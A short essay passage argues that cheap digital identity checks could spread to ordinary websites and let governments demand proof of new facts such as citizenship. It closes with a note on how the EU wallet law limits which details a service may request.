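If these systems catch on, the most important objection will be that easy checks lead to wider use. Asking for a passport drives customers away, so companies have a reason to ask rarely. A tap on a phone would drive away almost no one, so recipe sites and newspapers might start asking too, and people without a credential would lose access to much more than chatbots. Governments could also demand proof of new facts. With a credential that proved only citizenship, Anthropic could have carried out the US government's June 2026 order against foreign nationals within hours, without learning anyone's name.

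The EU's wallet law requires a service to register which details it intends to request, and bars it from requesting others. This limits what a chatbot company can request from the wallet, but not how many services can ask for proof of age.
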